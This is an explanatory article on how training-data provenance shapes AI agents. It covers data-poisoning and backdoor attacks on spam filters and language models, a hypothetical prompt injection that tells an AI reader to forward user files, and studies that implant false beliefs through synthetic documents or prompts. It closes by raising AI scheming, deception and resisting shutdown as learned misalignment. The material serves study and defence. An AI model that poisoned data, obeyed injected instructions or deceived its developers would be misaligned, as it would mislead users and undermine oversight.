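# Training-data provenance and trust: how the data an AI agent learns from shapes its later behaviour

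## How an AI agent learns, and who supplies the data

An AI agent is a language model that writes text and also acts through tools, for example to run commands, browse the web or edit files. Developers train it rather than programming its knowledge and habits line by line. They run very large amounts of data through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights so that its output fits the data better. This data largely determines what the agent later treats as fact, which sources it relies on and what it does when a command fails.

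Much of the data an AI agent learns from comes from people the developer has never met. How far anyone can trust the finished agent therefore depends partly on the data's provenance, the record of where it came from, who produced it and what they or others did to it. The data arrives in several learning phases, which are stages at which data changes what the agent later does, and different people can add data in each phase.

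### The learning phases

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge amount of text, and each wrong guess shifts the weights a little. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data in full, which makes its models unusually easy to describe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on 5.93 trillion tokens. About 76 per cent came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 14 per cent from academic PDFs and 7 per cent from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. So anyone whose web page ends up in the archive can add text to the pretraining data.

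Software does nearly all the checking. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion web documents. Blocklists of web addresses, limits on length and odd symbols, and a language detector cut these to about 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page by its similarity to a set of good examples, including explanatory forum answers and chatbot conversations. Because the classifier measures only similarity, a fluent page full of errors can score well. People also check samples. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which describes six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), counts reading randomly drawn documents among its most valuable practices. But the team's annotated web collection held 7.75 billion documents, which would take one person about 21,000 years to read at a thousand a day.

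Language models also write some pretraining text. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens and four smaller ones on about 22 trillion, and other language models had written roughly 10 trillion tokens of the supply. The model that directly wrote such text is known, but it was itself trained on text from other writers.

Midtraining is a shorter phase at the end of pretraining that uses more carefully chosen data. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens in this phase, and the K2-Horizon flagship used about 1.9 trillion. The people who wrote the data are not necessarily accountable for it. Nearly 6 per cent of the Olmo 3 mix began as Reddit posts and comments, which a commercial model rewrote as multiple-choice questions, so an anonymous commenter's claim can reach the model as the answer to an exam question.

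*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* describes a midtraining mix that Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) built for coding agents. About two fifths of the mix comes from 12.1 million pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, and includes the surrounding discussion where it exists. The team took only accepted pull requests from public GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, which are bookmarks that users give. Acceptance by a maintainer is a real human check, but the maintainer was judging a change to one project and wasn't assessing it as training data for an agent. When a pull request was tied to a reported problem, a language model also judged whether the fix matched the problem. The team filtered the other pull requests with fixed rules.

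Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs a request with a good answer or, for agents, a whole run of steps and tool calls. The amount of data varies widely. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) used 100,000 examples, while the K2 Team used 330 billion tokens for its flagship model. Staff and contractors can write demonstrations, but models now write many of them. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, produced most of the answers in the fine-tuning set that the K2 Team released with its previous model. Some checks on the data concern usefulness more than correctness. *OpenThoughts-Agent* kept the runs with more turns because those made better training data.

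Preference training gives a model two responses to the same request, with one marked as better, and shifts the model toward that one. The mark can come from human raters, another model or a rule. The K2 Team built its pairs from its small models' own outputs, to stop the models from repeating themselves in endless loops.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the result is scored, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 flagship practised in environments such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored each outcome. Since the model produces the attempts itself, whoever writes the tasks, the environment and the scoring rule influences what it learns. If the search engine is live, so does whoever wrote the pages it returns.

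Memory added after deployment does not change the model's weights. The agent stores notes, or its operator attaches a collection of documents, and this text shapes later sessions. OWASP, a software security non-profit, argues in *Development-time threats* that such a collection needs the same protection as training data because it also steers the model's behaviour.

| Phase | What the data is | Rough amount | Who can write to it | Who checks it |
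|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, papers, code, model-written text | Ettinger and colleagues: 5.9 trillion tokens; *K2-Horizon*: 5 to 22 trillion | Anyone who publishes online; makers of synthetic text | Automatic filters; people read samples |
| Midtraining | Selected web text, code histories, worked problems, agent runs | Ettinger and colleagues: 100 billion tokens; Singhal and colleagues: up to 500 billion | Contributors to public projects and forums; models that rewrite or generate text | Filters, model judges, tests on small training runs |
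| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | *OpenThoughts-Agent*: 100,000 examples; *K2-Horizon*: up to 330 billion tokens | Staff, contractors, dataset authors, teacher models | Developers, with programs and model judges |
| Preference training | Pairs of responses, one marked better | *K2-Horizon*: one brief stage for two small models | Raters, judging models, users whose feedback the developer collects | Developers, by sampling and agreement between raters |
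| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts, with scores | *K2-Horizon*: 4.7 of the flagship's 13.3 days of post-training | Authors of tasks, environments and scoring rules | Verifiers; developers who audit the scores |
| Memory | Stored notes and documents | From one sentence upward | Users, the agent, authors of whatever it reads | The operator's rules on what the agent may store |

The later phases use far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under 1 per cent of the pretraining figure. The phases also now overlap more in the kinds of data they use. The K2 Team turned 32.2 million fine-tuning conversations into plain text and added them to the pretraining data. For *No Second Run* (2026), researchers collected 134 billion tokens of agent data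 for pretraining, which used to include almost none. A record of who wrote a file has to stay with it from one phase to another, or the developer loses track of what the model learned from whom.

### Origin, integrity and truth

Developers often call data trusted, which should mean that they know who wrote and handled it and can hold those people to account. Data is untrusted if someone they do not know or cannot hold to account could have written or altered it. The term "trusted data" conflates three questions: where the data came from (provenance), whether anyone has changed it since a given point (integrity), and whether its content is true and harmless.

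Data can come from a known source, arrive unaltered, and still be wrong. Suppose a hospital publishes a leaflet on a medicine along with a checksum, a short code computed from the file that will almost certainly change if even one character does. A developer downloads the leaflet from the hospital's site and the checksum matches, so its origin and integrity are both sound. But the pharmacist who wrote the leaflet typed 50 milligrams instead of 5, so the developer has an exact copy of the error. An anonymous forum post may give the right dose with no provenance, and a stranger who corrects the figure in a copy of the leaflet without saying so makes it more accurate but breaks its integrity.

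The K2 Team knows which model wrote each synthetic document in its pretraining data and has released the pipelines that generated them, so the data's provenance is about as well documented as it can be. Yet the team trained on most of this text without verifying it. Nobody checked the mathematical solutions against reference answers or ran the generated programs. The team argues that a document contains thousands of small lessons, one per token. A line such as 2+2=5 contains one wrong lesson among many sound ones, and discarding the whole document would waste the rest.

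That argument is reasonable for random errors, which mostly cancel out, but weaker for errors that repeat. The K2 Team found that 73 per cent of the programming tasks GPT-OSS-120B wrote for it ended by wishing the reader good luck, and removed the phrase. The phrase is harmless, but it shows that text from a single model can repeat the same quirk millions of times. An attacker would want this kind of consistency, which the argument about random errors does not address.

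Provenance records and integrity checks both have limits. OWASP notes that provenance depends on accurate records and that a supplier can make false or incomplete claims. A checksum detects only changes made after it was computed, so if someone had already tampered with the file, the tampered version will pass. A signature can tie a file to its publisher more firmly, but it doesn't show whether the contents, such as a stated dose, are correct.

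### Poisoning, and an example from spam filters

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what the trained model does. It is older than language models. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), spam detectors were among the first uses of machine learning in computer security, and therefore among the first to be attacked. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (2019) points out that a filter that learns from the mail of known spammers treats that mail as ground truth, so the spammers supply part of its training data.

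The filters of the early 2000s counted words. Take one that has learned from 1,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, and a word, say "invoice", that occurs in 10 of each. Its frequency is 1 per cent on both sides, the ratio is 1, and the word tells the filter nothing. Now an attacker sends 90 more spam messages, all containing "invoice", and the filter trains on them. The word occurs in 100 of 1,090 spam messages and still in 10 of 1,000 legitimate ones:

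(100 / 1,090) ÷ (10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0917 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 9.2

The word "invoice" is now about nine times as frequent in spam as in legitimate mail. If the filter starts from even odds and the rest of a message is neutral, that word alone gives a spam probability of 9.2 / 10.2, or about 90 per cent. A filter with a 90 per cent threshold will block an honest supplier's bill. The attacker never touched the filter's code, and all 90 messages were correctly labelled as spam.

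Here the poison count (the number of poisoned items) is 90, and the poison rate (their share of the training data) is 90 out of 2,090, or 4.3 per cent. With 100,000 messages of each kind and the same starting frequencies, those 90 messages would raise the ratio only to about 1.09. A rule that counts words dilutes poison in proportion to the honest data. Only experiments can show whether a language model does the same.

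In 2011, Huang and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a real filter of this type, with messages that raised the spam score of every word in a dictionary instead of just one. Such an attack makes the filter almost unusable.

### Backdoors, prompt injection and honest mistakes

The owner of the filter above would soon notice that bills had stopped arriving. OWASP calls this kind of poisoning sabotage, because it spoils the response to ordinary inputs, and considers it relatively easy to detect. Backdoors are harder to detect. A backdoor is behaviour planted by training data that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. OWASP gives the example of a fraud detector that passes any payment of one specific amount. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't use that amount, and people can't find it by reading the model's weights.

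*Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) describes a backdoor that researchers planted in a spam filter to let marked spam through. The attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears, was nearly 100 per cent, while the filter still sorted unmarked mail satisfactorily.

Prompt injection works through the input an agent receives during use and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A web page might contain a hidden sentence telling any AI reader to forward the user's files, and an agent that opens the page may treat that sentence as an instruction. Once the page is removed, a fresh session behaves normally, whereas a poisoned model carries its planted behaviour to every user even after the source page is gone.

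The same text can attack a model's input and poison its training data. Spammers used to pad their messages with innocent words to get them past the filter, which is an attack on the input. But *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) explains that when a user trains the filter on such a message, the filter learns to treat the innocent words as evidence of spam. Similarly, an agent may read a hostile page, and a crawler may later copy that page into the training data of another model. Agent memory is a borderline case, because an injected instruction that the agent saves as a note outlasts the session and so becomes poisoning. OWASP defines data poisoning more broadly, to include tampering with any reference material that a model uses.

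Accidental bad data differs from poisoning only in intent. A model learns the same wrong dose from a pharmacist's misprint as from a deliberate forgery, and training does not distinguish between them. The difference matters a good deal to a defender, because an attacker can rewrite poisoned data to get past a filter.

### When the model can act

A spam filter that has learned something false loses mail, and a chatbot gives a false answer that a person may still doubt. An agent can act on the error itself. Suppose training text has taught a model that a malicious software package is the usual choice for reading spreadsheets. A chatbot would recommend the package to the user, whereas an agent would install it, with whatever access its operator has granted, and continue with its task.

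Agents also learn from data how to act. Singhal and colleagues' training mix includes trajectories (step-by-step records of agents at work) that contain about 30 million tool calls. The team masks the tools' replies during training, so the model learns to imitate only the agent's side of the record. Training on the replies as well made later results worse. With the replies masked, the model isn't trained to reproduce strangers' web pages that appear in the trajectories, but it still learns to respond to such pages as the recorded agent did.

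Further models then learn from these records. *No Second Run* reports that small and medium-sized open-weight models generated about 2 million trajectories, of which 1.1 million passed verification and became available for pretraining. If a bad lesson led one of those agents to take a harmful step and the verifier checked only whether the task succeeded, the step stays in the record as a demonstration.

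## What a model comes to believe, and which sources it learns to trust

Next-token training makes a document's tokens slightly more likely without checking whether the document is true. Yet the finished model treats some statements from its training data as fact when it answers questions that appeared nowhere in that data. Researchers say a model has internalised a statement if it treats the statement as true when it answers or acts in other contexts. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A model that has internalised the sentence will send a traveller who wants to see the tower to Rome, whereas a model that has only memorised it can repeat it word for word and still give directions to Paris. Researchers who write about a model's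 "beliefs" usually mean that it treats statements as true in this way, and leave open whether anything more lies behind the behaviour.

### How one document changes other answers

A short formula describes how a document affects answers to other questions. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts something. For a single answer the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer, so a lower loss means a more probable answer. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up. To learn from a document x, the training algorithm moves the weights a small distance the other way:

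new weights = old weights − η ∇L(x)

Here η is the step size. Now take some other question, q. For a small step, the loss on q changes by roughly its own gradient times the movement of the weights:

change in L(q) ≈ ∇L(q) · (new weights − old weights) = −η ∇L(x) · ∇L(q)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the total is positive, the two gradients are aligned, and learning the document also makes the answer to q more likely.

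Suppose a model has only two weights, η is 0.01, and the Eiffel Tower sentence has the gradient (2, 1). If a question about the nearest airport to the tower, with a Rome airport as the answer, has the gradient (1, 1), the dot product is 2 + 1 = 3. The loss on that answer therefore falls by 0.03, and its probability rises by about 3 per cent, for example from 2 per cent to 2.06 per cent. If a question about the boiling point of water has the gradient (−1, 2), the dot product is −2 + 2 = 0, so its answer doesn't change. The airport question with a Paris airport as the answer might have the gradient (−1, −1). The dot product is then −3, so the correct answer becomes less likely.

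One step hardly matters. But a hundred documents that each gave the same push would lower the loss by 3 and multiply the probability by about 20, from 2 per cent to 40. In a real model the gradients change after every step, and most training algorithms rescale them, so the formula is only a guide to one small step at a time. It does explain why the training loss doesn't reveal what a model has come to believe. A model may fit two documents equally well even though only one of them has moved its answers to other questions. (Influence functions, a method for tracing an answer back to training documents, start from the same product of gradients.)

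### Random tags as sources

If gradient alignment determines how far a document's content spreads, a model could learn more from one source than from another, provided earlier training had made the gradients of the first source's documents align better with those of related questions. In a plain-language summary of the work, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov asks the reader to imagine one made-up word defined on a Wikipedia page and another defined in a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People can learn to rely more on the Wikipedia page. Can a language model learn to do the same from ordinary training, without being told which source is better?

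To find out, Krasheninnikov and colleagues invented two sources that the model could not have seen before. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions and answers about 4,000 famous people, covering facts such as birth dates and occupations. A meaningless alias replaced each name, so the training data might describe "xyz" as a queen. Separate documents contained definitions, each made up of a tag, an alias and a real name. The tags were random six-character strings that represented the sources. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, so if xyz was a queen, the definition gave Cleopatra. Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched, so one might give Socrates for an alias whose answers placed its owner in the United Kingdom.

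The first stage of training contained definitions and questions for about 1,000 people under each tag. Each definition was in a different document from its questions, so the model had to connect them across the training set to benefit from the reliable tag. The second stage contained only definitions, for about 320 new people under each tag, and this time all of them were correct. Treating the tags differently therefore couldn't help the model in that stage, and it fitted both kinds of definition equally well. The researchers then asked it questions about the new aliases.

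The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new aliases, tags and division of the people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text, though no one had designed it to do so. When they asked more directly for the name behind an alias, overall accuracy was lower but the difference in accuracy between the tags was larger.

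In the second stage of that direct test, the researchers also included a third tag that the model had never seen. The model learned names better under this new tag than under the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. On this test, then, a reliable record gave a source no advantage over an unknown one, although the model still learned better under the reliable tag than under the one with a record of being wrong. When the researchers mixed both stages into a single training run, the model learned better under the reliable tag than under the new one, so the order of training seems to matter.

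The effect first became noticeable in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights and grew with model size. Part of that growth may come from greater knowledge rather than better judgment of sources, since a model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that a definition is wrong. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B, the larger GPT-Neo models, a small language model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, and an image classifier. Results for T5-3B, which has a different architecture, were mixed. The effect appeared only when the real name came last in the definition, which fits the known tendency of models that have learned "A is B" to fail at "B is A".

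The variation most relevant to hostile data changed how often each tag matched its reputation. When the tags carried no information, the model ignored them and went by whether a definition fitted the answers. When the tags matched their reputations for 95 per cent of people, the model internalised the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions. If pretraining on real text works the same way, an attacker who gains control of a well-regarded site also gains some of the trust the model has learned to place in it.

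In this experiment, "reliable" meant only that a tag's statements helped predict other training data. A source that repeats a popular misconception would pass that test on any subject where most of the training data repeats it too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model in this way, either accidentally or deliberately.

The gradients partly explain this result. After the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, the researchers computed the gradient of each new definition and of the questions about it. Under the reliable tag, these gradients pointed in more similar directions, as the formula above would require. When the researchers measured the squared distance between the gradients instead, they found no such effect or even the reverse, probably because the gradients under the reliable tag were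 also longer, and long gradients can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. The cause of the alignment remains unclear. Training in small batches is known to favour weights at which different examples' gradients align, and the effect did fade as batches grew, but the model's accuracy on everything else fell too.

The model might instead store the tag with the definition and look it up when answering a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In the standard set-up, the probe could not identify which tag had accompanied an alias's definition, so the model probably wasn't looking the tag up. If that is right, the model discounts a statement when it learns it, and a developer can't undo the discount later by asking the model to reconsider its sources.

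These results all come from artificial data and have no settled explanation, and the researchers acknowledge both limitations. A Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), restates the result and adds a related one. Models fine-tuned on several datasets in turn kept a trace of when they had learned each fact, and linear probes could tell early stages from late ones with about 90 per cent accuracy. So a model can retain some information about its training that no training document contains.

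### Attaching the source to the text

Real documents seldom come with anything as clear as a tag. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, note that developers usually discard a document's source, author and date before pretraining. The model then has to infer from the text's style what kind of source it came from. An obvious remedy is to keep the source with the text.

Fan and colleagues recount that Allen-Zhu and Li reported in 2024, from controlled experiments on synthetic data, that adding a special token to high-credibility documents could help a model. Allen-Zhu and Li also suggested that domain names such as wikipedia.org might work the same way for web pages. But in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' account of the experiment, whether a document was "useful" depended on how often its subject came up in the training data, not on whether its content agreed with other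 documents. If so, the experiment showed that models can use a label to concentrate on the well-covered part of a corpus containing a lot of junk, but it did not test whether they learn to doubt a source that has been wrong.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on real web text, with the site's domain name above each document for the first 90 per cent of pretraining. The loss covered only the document, so the model learned to predict the text given the site, but not the name itself. They left the names out for the last 10 per cent, because a model trained with them throughout did worse when they were missing. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 per cent over ten standard tests. A conventionally trained model scored 55.7 on the same amount of data and needed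 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The researchers report this as a 33 per cent reduction in training data, though they had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

These results could reflect trust or only faster learning. Gao and colleagues tested hashed addresses, which are meaningless codes that still differ from site to site, and concluded that the names mainly serve to group documents by source. That doesn't rule out trust, since the tags in the earlier experiment were meaningless too, but a model that learns everything somewhat faster would produce much the same pattern of benchmark scores. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the new method raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, while training a conventional model on 50% more data raised it to 37.8.

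The names changed what the model wrote. When Gao and colleagues put a trivia site's address above a set of common-sense questions, the model got 60.9 per cent right, against 54.7 with no address and 53.6 with 4chan's. Putting Wikipedia's address at the start made toxic output less likely. These results show that the model had learned what text from each site tends to be like, but not that it had discounted 4chan's claims when it learned them. A model could absorb those claims in full and still imitate the board only when its name appears. The researchers also got improvements from addresses they had made up. A site's name in a prompt is only text, so whoever writes the prompt can use any name.

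Fan and colleagues then tested which kinds of label speed up training. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and labelled the documents with full web addresses, with quality scores from 0 to 5, or with topic and format. Only the addresses sped up training. The model that saw them matched the conventional model's final score after 60 billion tokens, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the two models scored almost the same, at 46.9 and 46.7 per cent.

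Of the three labels, the quality score most directly marks which documents deserve attention, so a model that was ready to learn more from better documents should have used it. Instead, the average without examples fell slightly, to 45.8 per cent, and adding quality scores to the addresses wiped out the addresses' benefit. The scores may have failed simply because a classifier had computed them from the text, so they held little that the model couldn't work out by reading, whereas an address connects a page with others from the same place. The scores also measured educational value, which is not the same as truth.

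Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues had reported for their two-phase method, and they point to differences in data, models and test software. They also cite a study by Higuchi and colleagues on synthetic data, in which labels helped only if the later prompt was long enough to reveal the kind of text, and could do harm if it was short. This work is evidence that labels can speed up learning under some conditions and improve control over a model's style. None of these experiments showed that a model learns to trust one source over another, which would require pretraining it on two labelled sources that contradict each other about a fact, then removing the labels and seeing which version it adopts.

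### Implanting a false fact

Other researchers choose a false statement, write a large body of text that treats it as common knowledge, train a model on that text and check what the model believes afterwards. Safety researchers use this technique, called synthetic document fine-tuning, mostly to build test models with known false beliefs. It also shows fairly directly what a determined author of training data might achieve.

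Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each fact, they first described a world in which it was true, with background, evidence and consequences. A language model then wrote about 40,000 documents set in that world, including news stories, textbook passages and academic papers. These came to some 500 tokens each, or 20 million in total. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring the fact up everywhere. Twenty million tokens is very little compared with a pretraining corpus, but they made up half of a short training run on a finished model, so the figure is not direct evidence of how much poison a pretraining corpus would need.

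The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so it had nothing to unlearn, while others altered recent events covered in that data. Others were plausible but false technical claims, such as that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most extreme, which the researchers call egregious, contradicted basic science or history, for example by claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

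A model that has only learned to recite a sentence would pass a simple quiz, so Slocum and colleagues measured "depth of belief" in three ways. First, they checked whether the model used the false fact in tasks that didn't mention it. If it believes that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350, the higher figure should appear in code it writes for a smart oven, in its safety advice for a commercial bakery, and in its estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Second, they challenged the belief by telling the model that it had been trained on a falsehood and should reason from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a passage containing the false fact, and having a second model argue against it over four turns. Third, they examined whether the model represented the false statement internally in the same way it represents true ones.

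They ran the same tests on two methods that require fewer resources: a persuasive system prompt, which is a standing instruction the operator places before a conversation, and mechanistic editing, which rewrites the weights that seem to hold a fact. Editing performed poorly throughout. The prompt worked until someone challenged the model, which then often gave up the claim. Training on documents worked far better. Except with the egregious facts, models trained this way used the implanted belief in tasks and estimates, usually failed to spot it as an error, and held on to it in debate, sometimes trying to convince the other model that it was wrong.

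In one of the agent-style tasks, the researchers asked a model to repair a trading program. They had trained it on an invented theory that traders unconsciously place orders at price levels set by the Fibonacci sequence. The model proposed building the theory into the program and cited the fictitious researcher behind it as the scientific basis. The request was close to the subject, since it mentioned that traders seemed to cluster around certain percentages. But the training documents contained no trading programs, so the model applied the theory to code without an example to copy.

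Slocum and colleagues found that more reasoning made almost no difference to whether a model believed implanted facts. They implanted six in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, urged it to look for contradictions, and allowed it up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It changed its position in at most a tenth of cases. On the cake question, it recalled that 350 degrees is common advice but still settled on 450. Larger models believed the implanted facts at least as firmly as smaller ones, both in families from 1 to 72 billion parameters and in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little reason to question what they already believe.

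Training worked better on claims the model already found plausible. The probability that the model gave to the false answer before this training explained roughly 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most measures. The variety of the documents mattered too. With the total held at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of a single text did about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse when the model had to apply the fact elsewhere. The gradient formula predicts this, because the gradients of varied documents align with many different questions, while those of paraphrases align with the same few.

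The internal evidence is harder to interpret. Probes trained to separate true from false statements generally classed the implanted facts as true and the correct ones as false, except among the egregious facts. Slocum and colleagues then set a stricter test, implanting 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and training probes specifically to find the false ones. These probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model doubts the implanted facts, because synthetic documents differ from ordinary text in other ways, such as containing more words that express surprise. That difference has a practical use, as asking a model whether it holds any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one.

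How much of this counts as belief is disputed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model's beliefs are about as hard to determine after such training as before it, and that the model may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in certain contexts. Slocum and colleagues found a clear case of a belief that depends on context. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This distinction is of limited help to a developer whose agent acts on the false law, because the agent will do most of its work in contexts where nobody has asked for criticism.

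### When the source looks weak, or the document is marked as false

The implicit meta-learning result suggests that documents from respectable sources should implant a belief more strongly. Slocum and colleagues tested this by rewriting their documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to attribute them to invented but believable ones, or to remove every affiliation. All three versions implanted the belief equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer. It mattered much more that the documents were consistent with each other and stated the fact plainly and repeatedly.

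This result need not contradict the tag experiment. In that experiment, one tag was always right and the other always wrong, over a thousand people each, and the model had questions to check them against. In this one, all 40,000 documents agreed with one another and the training run included no rival source. A model may well learn to prefer one source over another when they compete, and still accept whatever it reads when nothing in the training run contradicts it. The second set-up looks more like an attack on an obscure subject, where the attacker's pages may be the only ones available.

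Slocum and colleagues then told the model that the documents were false. They put a notice at the top of each one saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. A longer version of the notice listed the false claims. Neither version had much effect, except on claims the model already had strong reason to reject.

| Added to every training text | Plausible false facts | Egregious false facts |
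|---|---|---|
| Short notice that the document is synthetic and false | Little or no change | Weaker belief |
| Notice that lists the false claims | Little or no change | Weaker belief |
| Instruction to pretend the claims are true, above a document | Weaker belief on the hardest test | No belief |
| Instruction to pretend the claims are true, above a chat | No belief | No belief |

When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the model pointed to the warning notices and identified the documents as false. But its ability to judge a document it was reading had little influence on what it learned from that document in training. Teaching the model about the technique in advance did not help either. The researchers first trained one model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing synthetic document fine-tuning, and it still adopted the false facts as firmly as before.

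The formula from earlier suggests one reason, although Slocum and colleagues did not measure gradients. Suppose a warning is followed by 500 tokens about baking cakes at 450 degrees. The loss covers those tokens, and the easiest way to predict them is to make 450 more likely after words about cakes and ovens. The warning would have to keep the gradient from changing the model's answers to ordinary questions about cakes, so that the model learned something like "in documents with this notice, cakes bake at 450". Apparently it does so only in part. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had seen a small version of the same effect when they replaced random tags with the words "is" and "isn't". The model remembered the "is" statements better when asked directly for a name, but not when asked about the person's country or similar attributes.

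Telling the model to pretend worked where the warnings had failed, at least in chats. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which the operator described the facts as false and instructed the model to act as if they were true. Without that instruction, the model answered truthfully. The researchers suggest, though this is a guess, that the training changed the part of the model that plays roles but not the part that speaks for itself. A developer who wants to train on false material, such as examples of misinformation for a detector, therefore can't rely on a label at the top of the file. It seems the training text must give the model some way to produce the false claim without asserting it.

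### Claims the model reads while it works

The claims discussed so far were learned in training. An agent also encounters claims in its context, on pages it opens and in instructions from its operator, and it treats the sources of those claims more selectively. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues placed each definition immediately before its question, their model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the other tag, even for people not included in that training. This kind of trust is far easier to produce than trust that depends on definitions and questions in separate documents, because the source and the claim are in the model's context together.

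A model can also keep track of where it got a claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a labelled field in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model often followed them in its answers, but when it did, it almost always mentioned that the information came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as belief only if it follows the false fact and doesn't cite the prompt. By that standard, the model believed 9 per cent of the facts on simple questions.

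They then trained the model out of this habit. They assembled about 10,000 false facts, with several hundred synthetic documents for each, and trained the model on every document with its own fact in the labelled field above it. Some documents had true facts in the field, so that the model would not learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood. After training on 100 facts, the model believed 65 per cent of facts it had never seen, and after 10,000 it believed 86 per cent. This resembles the experiment with the tags, except that the source is now a place in the prompt. The field's contents had always agreed with the text that followed, and the model learned to treat them as established, even when they contradicted its earlier knowledge.

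The resulting belief was shallower than one implanted through documents about a single fact. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then claimed that authoritative sources disagreed, it backed down more often. It also tended to name the prompt as its source for events after its training data ended, because it had no other knowledge of them. Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden doubt by translating the model's internal activity into words and counting terms such as "false" and "wrong". They found no more of these than for true facts. A further round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for following the fact without naming the prompt, which raised the belief scores. But the researchers say they trust those scores less because this round trained directly on the behaviour the scores measure.

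Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, a side effect that the prompt-based method largely avoided. Sutradhar and Roger asked each model whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones were real, then subtracted the average probability of "real" for the fictional things from the average for the real ones, so a perfect model would score 1. A poisoned belief may therefore do damage well outside its own subject, and a developer who tests only for that belief would miss the damage.

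These experiments used models that were small or no longer current by late 2026. Gao and colleagues worked with 1.6 billion weights, and Sutradhar and Roger mostly with 8 billion. Newer agents may treat the sources they are given differently, and a developer would have to test each agent. The worrying case is a model that has learned to trust a channel, such as a company's document store, and no longer mentions it. Anyone who can write to that channel can then put a claim into the agent's answers, with nothing to show the user where it came from.

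## How training text shapes the way a model behaves

Training text also affects the choices a model makes, even if nobody wrote the text for that purpose. Safety researchers call a model aligned if it acts as its developers intend, and misaligned if it works against them, for example by deceiving them or resisting a shutdown. The web has a lot of writing about misaligned AI, from science fiction to technical papers on how an AI might scheme. A model that has learned from these texts to expect AIs to scheme might scheme itself once a developer tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

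### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with four models of 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their training text about AI. Each learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model received unfiltered text. For another, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI, which made up about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two received the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news reports, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

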